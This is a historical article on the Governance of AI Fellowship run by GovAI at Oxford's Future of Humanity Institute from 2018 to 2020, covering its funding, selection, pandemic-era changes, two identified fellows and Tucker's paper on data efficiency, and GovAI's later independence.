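# Governance of AI fellowships at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2018–2020

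## AI governance research at Oxford before the fellowship, 2016–2018

The Governance of AI Fellowship was a three-month research visit to the University of Oxford for people who wanted to study how governments, companies and international bodies should deal with advanced artificial intelligence. The AI governance group (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched it in 2019 and took in twelve fellows over two years. GovAI was a small group. It dates the start of its work to 2016, but it did not formally exist until the end of 2017, and it left Oxford in 2021.

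The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, and it lasted until April 2024, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Its staff used philosophy, mathematics and social science to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including what might end them. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* already listed AI strategy as a core research area. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* defined AI strategy as the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. The other research areas in 2017 were AI safety, biological risk and "macrostrategy", the search for the considerations that matter most to the long-run future. The institute as a whole expected to spend about £1.3 million that year.

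"AI governance" is a later name for much the same field as AI strategy. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda, described the field's central problem as devising the global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. It placed this problem alongside AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build such systems. A safety researcher might ask how to make a system do what its designers intend, while a governance researcher asks whether the people building it have the time, incentives and organisational backing to get that right.

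The field was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects could match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe took this standard from Open Philanthropy, the American funder that later became FHI's largest backer. In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he defined it more loosely as AI that could radically disrupt wealth, power or world order. This definition does not require AI to be cleverer than people. Dafoe argued that the technology of 2017, given more data, sensors and computing power but no new algorithms, might bring mass unemployment, pervasive surveillance and a less stable nuclear balance. People could therefore work in the field without a settled view on superintelligence.

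### Dafoe's move from Yale

Dafoe had been curious about AI since his undergraduate years, but his doctorate and his early career at Yale were on war and great-power politics, and he had planned to wait until he had tenure to work on AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that he used to reassure friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the company DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that could beat people at the game. Dafoe contacted Bostrom and began to collaborate with FHI.

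By the autumn of 2017 Dafoe was on a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He was still an assistant professor at Yale and led a Global Politics of AI Research Group. In its update for that quarter, FHI described him as organising its strategy team with FHI's Carrick Flynn and writing a research agenda that was not yet public. So the move was mainly Dafoe's own, into a team that FHI had already begun to assemble. Miles Brundage was working there on the misuse of AI and Ben Garfinkel on international governance, and Jade Leung had just joined as a doctoral student in international relations. Another link with Yale was Baobao Zhang, a doctoral candidate in political science who was surveying public attitudes to AI regulation and was a visiting scholar elsewhere in Oxford, at Nuffield College.

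Open Philanthropy recommended funding for Dafoe's research in 2017, while he was at Yale. It then recommended a gift of £323,646 to Oxford for work he would lead at FHI on the global politics of advanced AI, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.

The group became a formal program in the last quarter of 2017, when the Future of Humanity Institute announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The Program was to follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on more advanced future systems.

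During 2018 the Program became the Center for the Governance of AI, though it remained a group inside FHI. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe wrote that the new name was meant to signal past and planned growth. He gave no date for the change, and people used both names for months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2018 Newsletter* still listed Dafoe as director of the Program. His own research agenda, dated 27 August, uses "Centre", in the British spelling, on its title page and "Program" in its first footnote.

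### The research agenda of August 2018

The agenda had been in draft since July 2017. It was the nearest thing the group had to a syllabus of open problems, and Dafoe wrote it to orient researchers who were new to them. He opened with a scenario. Suppose that a year from now a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in strategically important domains within six to 24 months. Those domains might include cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. The governance problem, for Dafoe, was to prepare for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. Among the questions he drew from it were these:

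- Which transformative capabilities will come first, and how will they work?
- What advice can researchers give to AI laboratories, governments and the public, now and at key moments later?
- What international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing dangerously for short-sighted advantage?

Dafoe sorted the field into three clusters. The "technical landscape" covered what AI could become, how fast, and how hard it would be to make safe. "AI politics" covered how firms, governments, publics and researchers would pursue their interests, along with inequality, surveillance, public opinion, trade and arms race dynamics. "AI ideal governance" covered which values people should serve, and through which institutions, if they managed to cooperate.

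The agenda was broad enough for an economist, a lawyer or a historian of diplomacy to find a topic in it. It gave them little help in choosing one, which Dafoe said was deliberate. He wrote that he could recommend priorities to a given individual, but that the research community as a whole should spread out according to comparative advantage, interest and insight. The agenda did lean towards extreme risks, because Dafoe thought they were often more urgent to anticipate and markets were less likely to deal with them. He was also writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good.

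It was less clear whether a newcomer could do anything useful in a few months. Dafoe warned in the agenda that learning such a new field could itself take several months. In the podcast he distinguished two sorts of work. The first, which Flynn had named "disentangling", meant working out what the problems were. Dafoe thought it the highest priority and hard to do at scale. The second consisted of modular projects defined clearly enough for someone to start at once, and these were the ones a visitor could hope to finish. His examples included case studies of earlier attempts to control or share a technology, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also suggested economic models of technological races, forecasting and public opinion research.

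In *Fireside Chat*, a public conversation with Anderljung, Garfinkel later described late 2018 as a low point for the field's written arguments. People had moved away from the reasons for concern that Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and had published little to replace them. Newcomers tended to assume that insiders had a good understanding that they had not published. Garfinkel thought they were wrong, though he granted that they could not easily know what existed in unpublished documents. Because so much of the discussion was unpublished, time in Oxford was probably more useful to a beginner than it would have been in a field with textbooks.

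### Ways in before 2019

FHI hired through ordinary advertisements. Around the turn of 2016 it was looking for a salaried research fellow in AI policy, and the Future of Life Institute publicised the post in *The Future of Humanity Institute is Hiring*. But people at the start of their careers had a more haphazard route into the institute.

Garfinkel's own entry into the field was haphazard. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and was losing faith in the philosophy of physics as a useful career around 2016, when Dafoe was looking for research assistants. Garfinkel took the job and did it for about a year alongside another at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He recalled "a fairly non-competitive process", since few people were interested then, and his advice to his past self was to check his email and get really lucky. He is now GovAI's executive director, according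 to its staff page *Ben Garfinkel*. His recollection alone cannot show how the group chose everyone else, but Dafoe, who was hiring, gave a similar account. Asked on Wiblin and Harris's podcast about the "on-ramp" into the field, Dafoe said that it was partly a matter of emailing someone, perhaps Flynn, or else applying for an internship or a longer post at FHI. He also conceded that the group was struggling to build a career pipeline.

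Internships were the most regular of these routes. FHI had taken interns on AI strategy since at least 2017. Clare Lyle worked with Brundage that spring on a workshop report about AI and security, and a few months later Tamay Besiroglu joined to build game-theoretic models of AI races and look for interventions that might make them less dangerous. At the start of 2018, FHI was still accepting applications for an "AI Policy and Governance Internship" and a separate internship in AI safety and reinforcement learning. Its notice didn't give the governance internship's length, pay or duties. Dafoe names no interns in the group's annual report for 2018.

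Other people came as affiliates, researchers based at other institutions who worked with the group. Dafoe wrote that they were "often in residence" and came from universities such as ETH Zurich and Yale, but he did not say how many there were in 2018 or how long they stayed. He mentioned the work of several researchers in the group's circle, including Matthijs Maas and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, but did not say whether they were staff, affiliates or visitors, so his report can't be used to list the year's visitors. Short stays evidently continued. About a year after the Program began, Monrad and Stehlík published *An Interview with Ben Garfinkel, Governance of AI Program Researcher*, in which Garfinkel listed the Center among organisations that were hiring or accepted interns or visitors.

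Dafoe lists no fellowship among the group's activities in 2018. The internship and the residencies were separate from the later fellowship, so the people who held them were not early fellows. Markus Anderljung, who joined GovAI as a project manager and took on much of its recruitment, later said that since 2016 the field had failed to build institutions that gave people clear pathways into it. He gave the fellowship as one example of how to do so.

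### Staff, money and demand at the end of 2018

Dafoe counted five full-time researchers in the core team in 2018, not including affiliates. In the podcast he had said almost a dozen people were working on AI governance, presumably because he was including part-timers, students and colleagues elsewhere in FHI. The team and its collaborators produced more than ten pieces of research that year, including *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding's study of Chinese AI policy, and Remco Zwetsloot's syllabus on AI and international security, which was meant partly for readers new to both subjects. Leung and Anderljung had recently become project managers, adding the equivalent of one and a half full-time posts.

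Dafoe reported three sums of money. The largest, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, went to FHI as a whole and was reported in the Oxford Martin School's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018). It was about ten times what the institute had expected to spend in 2017, but Dafoe did not say what share would reach his group. GovAI itself received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The third sum was a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, on which the group collaborated with Zhang. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the fund's programme, put the average grant made through its own networks at about the same amount. Dafoe did not link any of the three sums to the cost of hosting visitors.

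More researchers wanted to come than the group could take. Dafoe wrote that it continued to receive many applications and expressions of interest from across the world, and that he and FHI's operations staff were trying to expand their capacity to hire. He looked to two new FHI schemes to bring in research talent, a set of doctoral scholarships and the Research Scholars Program. Both were for the institute as a whole, and GovAI had no regular intake of its own until it launched the fellowship in 2019. That year, its core team grew from five researchers to seven.

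## How the fellowship worked and chose its fellows, 2019–2020

Markus Anderljung put out the first call for fellows in early 2019. GovAI wanted a few people to spend around three months on AI governance research, and expected them to be at the level of doctoral students or postdocs, though it set no strict requirements. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, included a summary of the call in his *Alignment Newsletter* that February, with deadlines of 28 February for a first round and 28 March for a second. It's unclear from the summary how the rounds differed, but they were probably two chances to apply for the same places, since GovAI reported only one cohort for the year.

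The fellowship was meant to help people get up to speed with AI governance research and to let them test whether they were suited to it, according to *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session (Anderljung, 2020). Fellows spent their time on research, but publishing a paper was not one of the aims. One reader had a half-finished proposal on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt the European Union's rules, and asked how to make the work useful to FHI. Anderljung replied that it would be best to write it with someone at the institute, and that the fellowship was one way to do so. He also thought that people have most of their impact in a job after their first year in it, which would mean that a three-month stay mattered mainly for what the fellow did next.

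The terms are mostly unknown. GovAI did not state in its annual reports for 2019 and 2020 whether it paid fellows a stipend, or how much. FHI listed the fellowship among its openings as a three-month visit and told interested people to sign up for its newsletter. Anderljung counted sorting out visas among GovAI's administrative tasks, but did not mention whether they were for fellows, staff or other guests. The only selection criterion on record is the expected academic level, and there is no record of what applicants had to submit, whether GovAI interviewed them or who made the decisions.

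### Applications and places

GovAI received over 250 applications in 2019 and took five fellows that summer, an acceptance rate below 2%. In the second year it took seven fellows and put the acceptance rate at "around 5%" (GovAI, 2020). It did not give the number of applications, but a 5% rate would mean 140, and a rate between 4.5% and 5.5% would mean about 127 to 156.

On these figures, applications fell by more than 40% in a year. The pandemic might account for some of the fall, or the group might have advertised less widely. The fall may also have been smaller, because the estimate of 140 applications assumes that GovAI's acceptance rate counts the people who took part, and it could count offers instead. If GovAI had offered ten places and three people had declined, a 5% rate would imply 200 applications.

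Anderljung wrote in September 2020 that GovAI received many more good applications than it could accept. Its core team had seven researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020, so in each year there were roughly three fellows for every four core researchers. It could also draw on 16 affiliates and collaborators in 2019 and 21 in 2020, but many of them had jobs elsewhere. A much larger intake would have put a heavy load on the few people available to supervise the fellows.

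Applicants had few alternatives. In a 2020 talk with Garfinkel, Anderljung mentioned similar openings at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, DC, and junior roles at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. He guessed that fewer than a dozen such roles came up each year. If he was right, even five or seven places at Oxford noticeably increased the number of ways into the field.

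### The second year and the pandemic

At the end of 2019, GovAI planned to run two cohorts in 2020, one in spring and one in summer. In the conversation with Garfinkel, Anderljung put the scheme at ten fellowships a year, which would make two cohorts of five, each the size of the first. GovAI did not reach ten in either year, so the figure is better read as a plan than as a count.

By the end of March 2020, everybody at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was working from home. FHI reported that it had tightened its precautions a little before the rest of the university and the country, and that it now operated entirely online. A spring cohort would have been arriving or preparing to arrive at about this time. Anderljung did not yet know whether GovAI could bring fellows to Oxford even for the summer.

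It is unclear what happened to the spring cohort. In its report for the year, GovAI said it ran "another round" of the fellowship and welcomed seven fellows. The singular "round" suggests that GovAI dropped the spring cohort or merged it with the summer one, but one word in a summary is weak evidence. GovAI also did not record how many of the seven came to Oxford and how many worked remotely. Given how FHI was operating, some fellows probably worked remotely, but not necessarily all.

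The next call for applications was delayed. In September 2020 Anderljung expected it to open within about a month, for fellows starting in January or July 2021. By the time GovAI wrote its annual report, it expected to open applications in spring 2021, which ruled out a January start. GovAI gave no reason for the delay, but it was busy that autumn. Anderljung was hiring a second project manager to work alongside him, and FHI was recruiting researchers at three levels of seniority for all its groups, including GovAI. Jade Leung left the management team during the year, and Alexis Carlier then joined it as a project manager.

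### Supervision and the choice of a topic

Anderljung supervised a few of the fellows. There is no record of how GovAI assigned supervisors to the others or how often they met. To help people choose a topic, Anderljung said, GovAI often asked them, for example when they joined as fellows, to write down at least five research ideas and rate each on criteria such as fit, importance, excitement and tractability. He explained that researchers easily get stuck on an early idea when they could find a better one.

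Anderljung did not explain the four criteria further. Fit presumably means how well the project suits the person's skills, and tractability how likely the person is to make progress on it. In the invented example in the table below, a fellow trained in law scores each idea from 1 to 5. The first four topics come from questions Anderljung said he would like someone to work on. He did not specify a scale or a way to combine the ratings, so the scale and the totals are also invented.

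| Research idea | Fit | Importance | Excitement | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will companies outside Europe follow EU rules on AI? | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| How should an oversight board for a technology company work? | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Could anyone have foreseen public resistance to nuclear power? | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| How could governments monitor the computing power used for AI? | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
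| A mathematical model of a race between AI developers | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The lawyer rates the question about computing power as the most important of the five, but it ranks low overall because it needs technical knowledge that the lawyer doesn't have and could hardly acquire in three months. The question about EU rules ranks first, though it doesn't get the top score for either importance or excitement. An engineer scoring the same five ideas might rank monitoring first. The method therefore matches topics to people, much as Dafoe had recommended in his research agenda.

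Anderljung, by contrast, advised beginners to find people they could learn from and work closely with them. He thought this was much easier if beginners supported a senior researcher's existing agenda than if they tried to win the researcher over to their own ideas. The senior researcher then clearly benefits, and the beginner sees up close how an experienced researcher judges a question. Anderljung considered working as a research assistant to a great researcher one of the best ways to learn. The two pieces of advice are compatible if some of the five ideas come from a supervisor's agenda, but by his reasoning a fellow who listed only their own ideas would find it harder to work closely with a senior researcher.

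His other suggestions were practical and meant for researchers in general. He advised them to decide at the start what kind of output they were writing, because converting a piece from one style to another could take up to 20 hours. They should outline early, start writing before they felt ready and discuss their ideas often. When asking busy people for feedback, they should point to the passages and questions that mattered most. The person managing the research could help by setting deadlines, organising talks and introducing people to one another.

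### Other schemes at FHI

FHI ran several schemes for visitors and early-career researchers at about the same time, and their names are easy to confuse. Its list of openings distinguished them by length and subject:

| Scheme | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI Fellowship | Three months | Research on the governance of advanced AI |
| AI Alignment Fellowship | Three months or more | Research on the theory or design of AI aligned with human aims |
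| Summer Research Fellowship | Six to eight weeks | Work on anything related to FHI's interests, as part of a cohort |
| Research Scholars Programme | Two years | Training for people without a doctorate, or postdocs changing fields |
| DPhil scholarships | A doctorate at Oxford | Funding for doctoral students in areas relevant to FHI |
| Academic visits | Days to a year | A research project with an FHI researcher as host |

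The AI Alignment Fellowship was the closest in form to the governance fellowship, but it was for AI safety research. The academic visits were more like the informal stays of 2018, since a visitor began by proposing a project to a possible host. The doctoral scholarships and the Research Scholars Programme were much longer commitments. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight awards to doctoral students starting in 2019–20, with full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme.

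The Summer Research Fellowship is the programme most likely to be confused with GovAI's own fellowship. FHI launched it in early 2020 to replace a summer fellowship that the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted to stop running. FHI first planned to bring six to twelve people to Oxford from 13 July to 21 August, according to Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020). FHI promised a generous stipend and a limited number of visas for exceptional applicants from outside the EU. These terms don't show what GovAI offered its fellows.

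When the pandemic came, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch ran the summer scheme online instead and took 27 fellows. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes the scheme in far more detail than GovAI published about its own fellowship. Applicants sent a CV and a research proposal. The organisers interviewed about 50 of the roughly 300 applicants and accepted around 9% of the total, nearly twice GovAI's rate for that year. They found 18 volunteer mentors, from FHI and five other organisations, for 24 of the fellows. Most mentors met their fellows weekly for 30 to 60 minutes.

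The summer scheme is also the nearest evidence of how a remote fellowship at FHI went that year. The organisers asked fellows to rate each part of it, and mentoring scored highest and the default online office lowest. Fellows gave the scheme an average of 8.6 out of 10 when comparing it with what they would otherwise have done. But 15 of the 27 reported some mental health difficulty, and four of them said the fellowship had contributed, for example through open-ended commitments or feelings of being an impostor. Hadshar and Lorch concluded that going online had let them take more people, but that meeting in person would still have been better in many ways, especially for culture and networking.

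They also thought six weeks was slightly too short for a research project, though they did not consider finished research the main benefit. GovAI gave its fellows about twice as long, and its scheme was much smaller, with seven fellows. It could have had some of the same problems online, but the ratings from one scheme can't be applied to the other.

Thirteen of the 27 summer fellows worked on AI governance, one more than the number of GovAI fellows in 2019 and 2020 combined. Anderljung supervised people on both schemes. Someone whose CV mentions AI governance research at FHI in the summer of 2020 could therefore have been in either group, and the fellowship's title is the safest way to tell which.

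## The fellows, their research and their later careers

GovAI published the number of fellows in its annual reports but did not name them. The only confirmed fellow is Aaron Tucker, a computer scientist who came to Oxford in the summer of 2019. Stefan Torges was probably a fellow in 2020, but the evidence for him is weaker. Others may well be identifiable from their own CVs.

| Year | Fellows | Confirmed | Probable | Unidentified |
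|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | Aaron Tucker | None | 4 |
| 2020 | 7 | None | Stefan Torges | 6 |

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which came out of Tucker's fellowship, gives a partial clue to the rest of the 2019 group. It thanks that summer's GovAI team and names ten people. Seven appear in GovAI's report for the year as researchers, doctoral students or affiliates. The other three, Sören Mindermann, Maximilian Negele and Chris Byrd, do not appear in it. Some of them could have been fellows, but they could equally have been students, interns or collaborators.

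This list excludes several better-known people from those years. GovAI described Toby Shevlane as a researcher when he joined in 2019, and a year later it described Cullen O'Keefe and Peter Cihon as affiliates. The two affiliates could have been fellows earlier, but the label alone is no reason to list them.

### Aaron Tucker

Tucker studied computer science at Harvard, where he was co-president of the student effective altruism group. After graduating in 2016, he spent three years at Sendwave, which handles money transfers to African countries, and became its head antifraud engineer. According to the CV on his website, the rate of losses to fraud fell by roughly 90% while he was there. He also tried AI safety research in the summer of 2018, as a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. There he worked on inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring an agent's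 goals from its behaviour.

He left Sendwave in May 2019, held the GovAI fellowship from June to August and began a doctorate at Cornell in August. American universities usually make doctoral offers in the spring, so he had probably chosen Cornell before he arrived in Oxford. He gave a talk at FHI on his project in August, and the finished paper was one of five GovAI papers at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York the following February.

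The project studied "data efficiency", which is how well an AI system performs for a given amount of training data. Tucker and his co-authors found it only partly right that small firms would catch up if systems needed less data. That expectation came from a common assumption that the companies with the most data had a lead others could not easily close.

They had good reason to expect the need for data to fall. People can learn to recognise an unfamiliar written character from a single example, whereas the deep learning systems of the time needed very large datasets. Researchers were already working on transfer learning, which applies what a system has learned from one dataset to another task, and active learning, which selects the most informative examples. A fall in the need for data could also affect international politics. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had argued that abundant data gave China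 an advantage in AI, which would presumably shrink if data mattered less.

### The model of data efficiency

The paper is theoretical, though it draws on earlier measurements of how performance grows with data. Tucker and colleagues wrote a system's performance as a function f(d) of its quantity of training data, d, and made two assumptions. More data always improves performance, and beyond some point each extra example helps less than the one before. They then described an improvement in data efficiency in three ways:

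- **f(d + c)**: every developer in effect receives the same extra amount of data, c. This suits transfer learning and simulated data.
- **f(a × d)**, with a greater than 1: every example is worth more. This suits active learning and better sensors.
- **f(g(d))**, with g(d) greater than d: a general form that includes the other two.

All three produce an "access effect" and a "performance effect". The access effect is that a developer needs less data to reach any given level of performance, which helps newcomers. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps the same data gets a better system, which helps everyone, including the leading firms.

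An invented example shows how the two effects can oppose each other. Suppose a system trained on d thousand examples makes mistakes in 1/√d of cases. A small firm has 100,000 examples and 10,000 customers, and a large firm has 10 million of each. A new technique, available to both, makes each example as useful as four. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth £1 per customer.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
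|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy after | 95% | 99.5% |
| Average number of correct answers before a mistake | 9, rising to 19 | 99, rising to 199 |
| Value of the improvement | £50,000 | £5 million |

The small firm reaches an accuracy that would previously have required 400,000 examples, and the gap in accuracy between the firms halves, from nine percentage points to four and a half. If customers won't buy a product that is less than 95% accurate, the small firm can now enter the market. The large firm's accuracy improves by only a tenth as much, but it has a thousand times as many customers, so it earns a hundred times as much from its improvement.

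Tucker and his co-authors gave several reasons why incumbents might benefit in this way. Large AI firms tend to have more "complements", such as products to improve and customers to sell them to. In a market where the best system takes nearly all the business, success depends on rank, and a technique that everyone can use doesn't change the ranking. They also pointed out that some products, such as driverless cars, are worthless below a certain level of performance. If the product in the table needed 99.5% accuracy, the new technique would allow only the large firm to enter the market.

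Their remaining argument is that a leader whose system is already close to perfect can still gain a lot by improving it. If the system's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, the expected number of successful attempts before a failure rises from 99 to 999, about a tenfold improvement for a customer who cares about how long a system runs without failing. A very reliable system can also serve as a component of another product, as when the payment company Alipay let customers pay by face recognition.

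The paper's weak point is the link between a system's accuracy and a firm's earnings, which Tucker and colleagues did not measure. They called this a major complication and a subject for future research. They also left out the cost of computing power and assumed in places that all firms had the same algorithms. The paper therefore gives good grounds for doubting that data efficiency must make competition more equal, but it can't be used to predict which firms would gain in a particular industry.

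### Privacy, misuse and robustness

The effect on privacy depends partly on whether an additional piece of data becomes more or less valuable. If it becomes more valuable, companies have a stronger reason to collect it, though they can also better afford to protect privacy when they do. If it becomes less valuable, they have less reason to build new surveillance systems.

Tucker and his co-authors claimed that the value of an extra example falls in the first version of their model, f(d + c), and rises in the second, f(a × d). The first claim follows from diminishing returns, but the second isn't always true. Multiplying the data by a makes the slope of the curve a × f′(ad), and diminishing returns can make f′(ad) small enough to outweigh the factor of a. In the invented example above, where a is 4, the value of an extra example halves. It would stay the same with a logarithmic curve, which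 some of the studies they cited had found. The direction is therefore still an open question, as they concluded, but the second model gives less reason to expect a rise than they suggested.

Privacy could get worse even if firms wanted less new data. They would still have the equipment they had built to collect it. They could also infer more from the data they held. A company might need fewer records to predict that a customer was pregnant. Because its existing data had become more useful as a whole, it might also be more reluctant to delete any when asked.

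Misuse raises a similar problem, since lower data requirements give more people access to a capability, including people who want to do harm. The paper's clearest case is fake video, which would be much less disruptive if it needed thousands of hours of footage of the target, but one system could work from as few as 32 frames. Defenders gain access too. A program that finds software flaws can help an attacker break in or help the developer fix the flaws before release. Tucker and his colleagues concluded that the net effect depended on which side improved faster and how widely people adopted defences.

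Here the project drew on other GovAI work, by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, more investment favoured the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. If better data efficiency acts like extra investment by both sides, it could worsen some threats before reducing them. Tucker and his co-authors cited the work but did not draw that conclusion.

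They were more worried about robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. Large datasets contain more rare cases. An input that occurs once in 50,000 times will turn up about 20 times in a million examples, but only about twice in 100,000. A developer who can get good results from the smaller set may release a system that has been trained and tested on hardly any such inputs. The authors proposed that developers deliberately seek out unusual cases in testing. They also saw one gain for safety. Human feedback is especially expensive data, so methods that rely on people to oversee AI systems would become more practical if those systems could learn from less of it.

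### Tucker's later career

At Cornell, Tucker worked with the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims and held a scholarship from Open Philanthropy. Most of his doctoral research was technical, but some was close to the fellowship project. A 2023 paper dealt with systems that must pay to find out how good their choices were, another case of learning from scarce data. In the summer of 2022 he interned at Microsoft Research, where he studied how recommendation policies affect the connections in a network.

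He also kept up an interest in governance. In 2023 he presented a workshop paper on how corporate tort law could inform AI governance. Two years later he and Colin Doyle published a paper on giving language models a legal practice guide. By then Tucker had joined FAR, an AI safety research organisation, and co-authored a study of how the robustness of language models changes with their size. Another co-author was Adam Gleave, with whom he had written up his Berkeley research in 2018. That connection may have mattered as much to his later career as the summer in Oxford.

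### Stefan Torges

The business directory The Org lists Stefan Torges as a visiting fellow at FHI from January to April 2020 and a research affiliate from June. The dates fit a three-month fellowship and the spring cohort that GovAI had planned for that year. Torges also worked with Anderljung, who supervised some of the fellows. But FHI had other kinds of visitor, and the directory does not name the GovAI Fellowship. GovAI's 2020 report credits Torges without giving him a title, but this is not evidence that he wasn't a GovAI fellow, because the same report identifies Tucker only by his university.

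If Torges was a fellow, at least part of the spring cohort went ahead, starting in January. He would have been most of the way through his stay when FHI began working from home.

Torges's known project was GovAI's response to the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence. The Commission published the White Paper in February 2020, about a month into his visit, and invited comments on its plans for regulating AI. Torges led the response and wrote it with Anderljung and the rest of the team. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he concentrated on the "ecosystem of trust", the Commission's name for the regulatory part of its plans, and on the accompanying international efforts. GovAI supported the general approach, believing it could reduce the risks of AI to Europeans' safety and rights.

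Anderljung explained why a group concerned with transformative AI should care about European legislation. He thought work on EU policy might do about as much good as work on American policy over the next few years, because the White Paper was about to become law and American legislators were less inclined to regulate. He also thought the Brussels effect might spread European rules abroad, though he was not certain this would happen with AI. Companies that can't afford to lose their European customers, or to make a separate product for them, may apply the European standard everywhere and then press other governments to hold their competitors to it.

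The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept the White Paper's central idea of binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. It went further by banning some uses outright and setting separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. GovAI and FHI described the subject of the response in their notices but not its individual recommendations, so it is unclear from them which of these provisions Torges and his colleagues would have welcomed. Even a close match would be weak evidence of influence, since many other organisations sent comments to the Commission.

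Before he came to Oxford, Torges studied philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive science at Magdeburg and then ran Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising organisation. In November 2018 he became director of operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. The Org lists him in that job without a break until June 2023, so he apparently kept it during his visit to FHI.

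Much of Stefan Torges's later work has involved fellowships like the one he probably held. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he posted about an introductory fellowship in December 2021 and announced the Center's summer research fellowship in March 2023. He was later head of fellowship at Non-Trivial, which runs a programme for teenagers. According to his Forethought staff profile, he launched the Center's fellowship programme and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants at Macroscopic Ventures. He is now head of strategic initiatives at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

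### What two people can show about twelve

Tucker and Torges both wrote with Anderljung, on questions that mattered whether or not superintelligence was near. Their projects suited a short visit because each had a clear scope. Tucker needed a simple model and a reading of the existing literature, while Torges had a published proposal to answer. But projects like these also leave a public record. A fellow who spent three months on an internal memo, or on an idea that didn't work, would be much harder to find.

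The evidence on later careers has the same problem. Both men still work on the risks of advanced AI, though neither was listed as staff or an affiliate on GovAI's *Team* page in November 2026. If Torges was a fellow, somewhere between two and all twelve of the fellows stayed in the field. People who stay in research tend to keep public lists of their publications and past posts, while someone who went into the civil service or an unrelated business has less reason to mention a short visit to Oxford.

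It is also unclear how much the fellowship changed even these two careers. Tucker had already done AI safety research and was about to start a doctorate, and Torges already had a job at a research organisation in a neighbouring field. Both had links to effective altruism before they came. A fellow who found that AI governance didn't suit them and moved on to other work would also have benefited, but no such person is on record.

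## The fellowship after GovAI left Oxford, 2021–2026

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 because Allan Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, which he would have had to do for GovAI to remain an Oxford research centre. GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit. It said it had already considered this because a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead and more room to expand. By then, most people in its network also worked elsewhere, at other universities, companies and think tanks.

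The EA Forum's reference entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the group's independence to June 2021. GovAI announced its relaunch as a nonprofit on 29 October. Ben Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe president. At first GovAI depended on a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that takes legal and financial responsibility for a new one. It later called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation.

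One reader of the original announcement saw a severe conflict of interest in the plan for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader. GovAI studied how governments might regulate AI companies, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict, and that it wanted a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. When it relaunched, it published its principles on conflicts of interest and said that it did not accept money from private companies.

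It is unclear whether any fellows came in 2021. GovAI had expected to open applications that spring, but by the summer it was leaving the university. The next cohort in its list of updates is the 2022 Summer Fellowship. The list has no entries for the 2019 and 2020 fellows either, so the lack of one for 2021 is weak evidence that there was no cohort that year.

### The closure of FHI

The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Oxford froze the institute's hiring in late 2020, which shocked its staff. The freeze might explain why GovAI postponed its call for fellows that autumn, though a three-month fellow may not have counted as a hire.

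The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. It said the faculty had stopped it from fundraising or hiring since 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, which led the institute to close on 16 April 2024. The student newspaper Cherwell reported that Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, described a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

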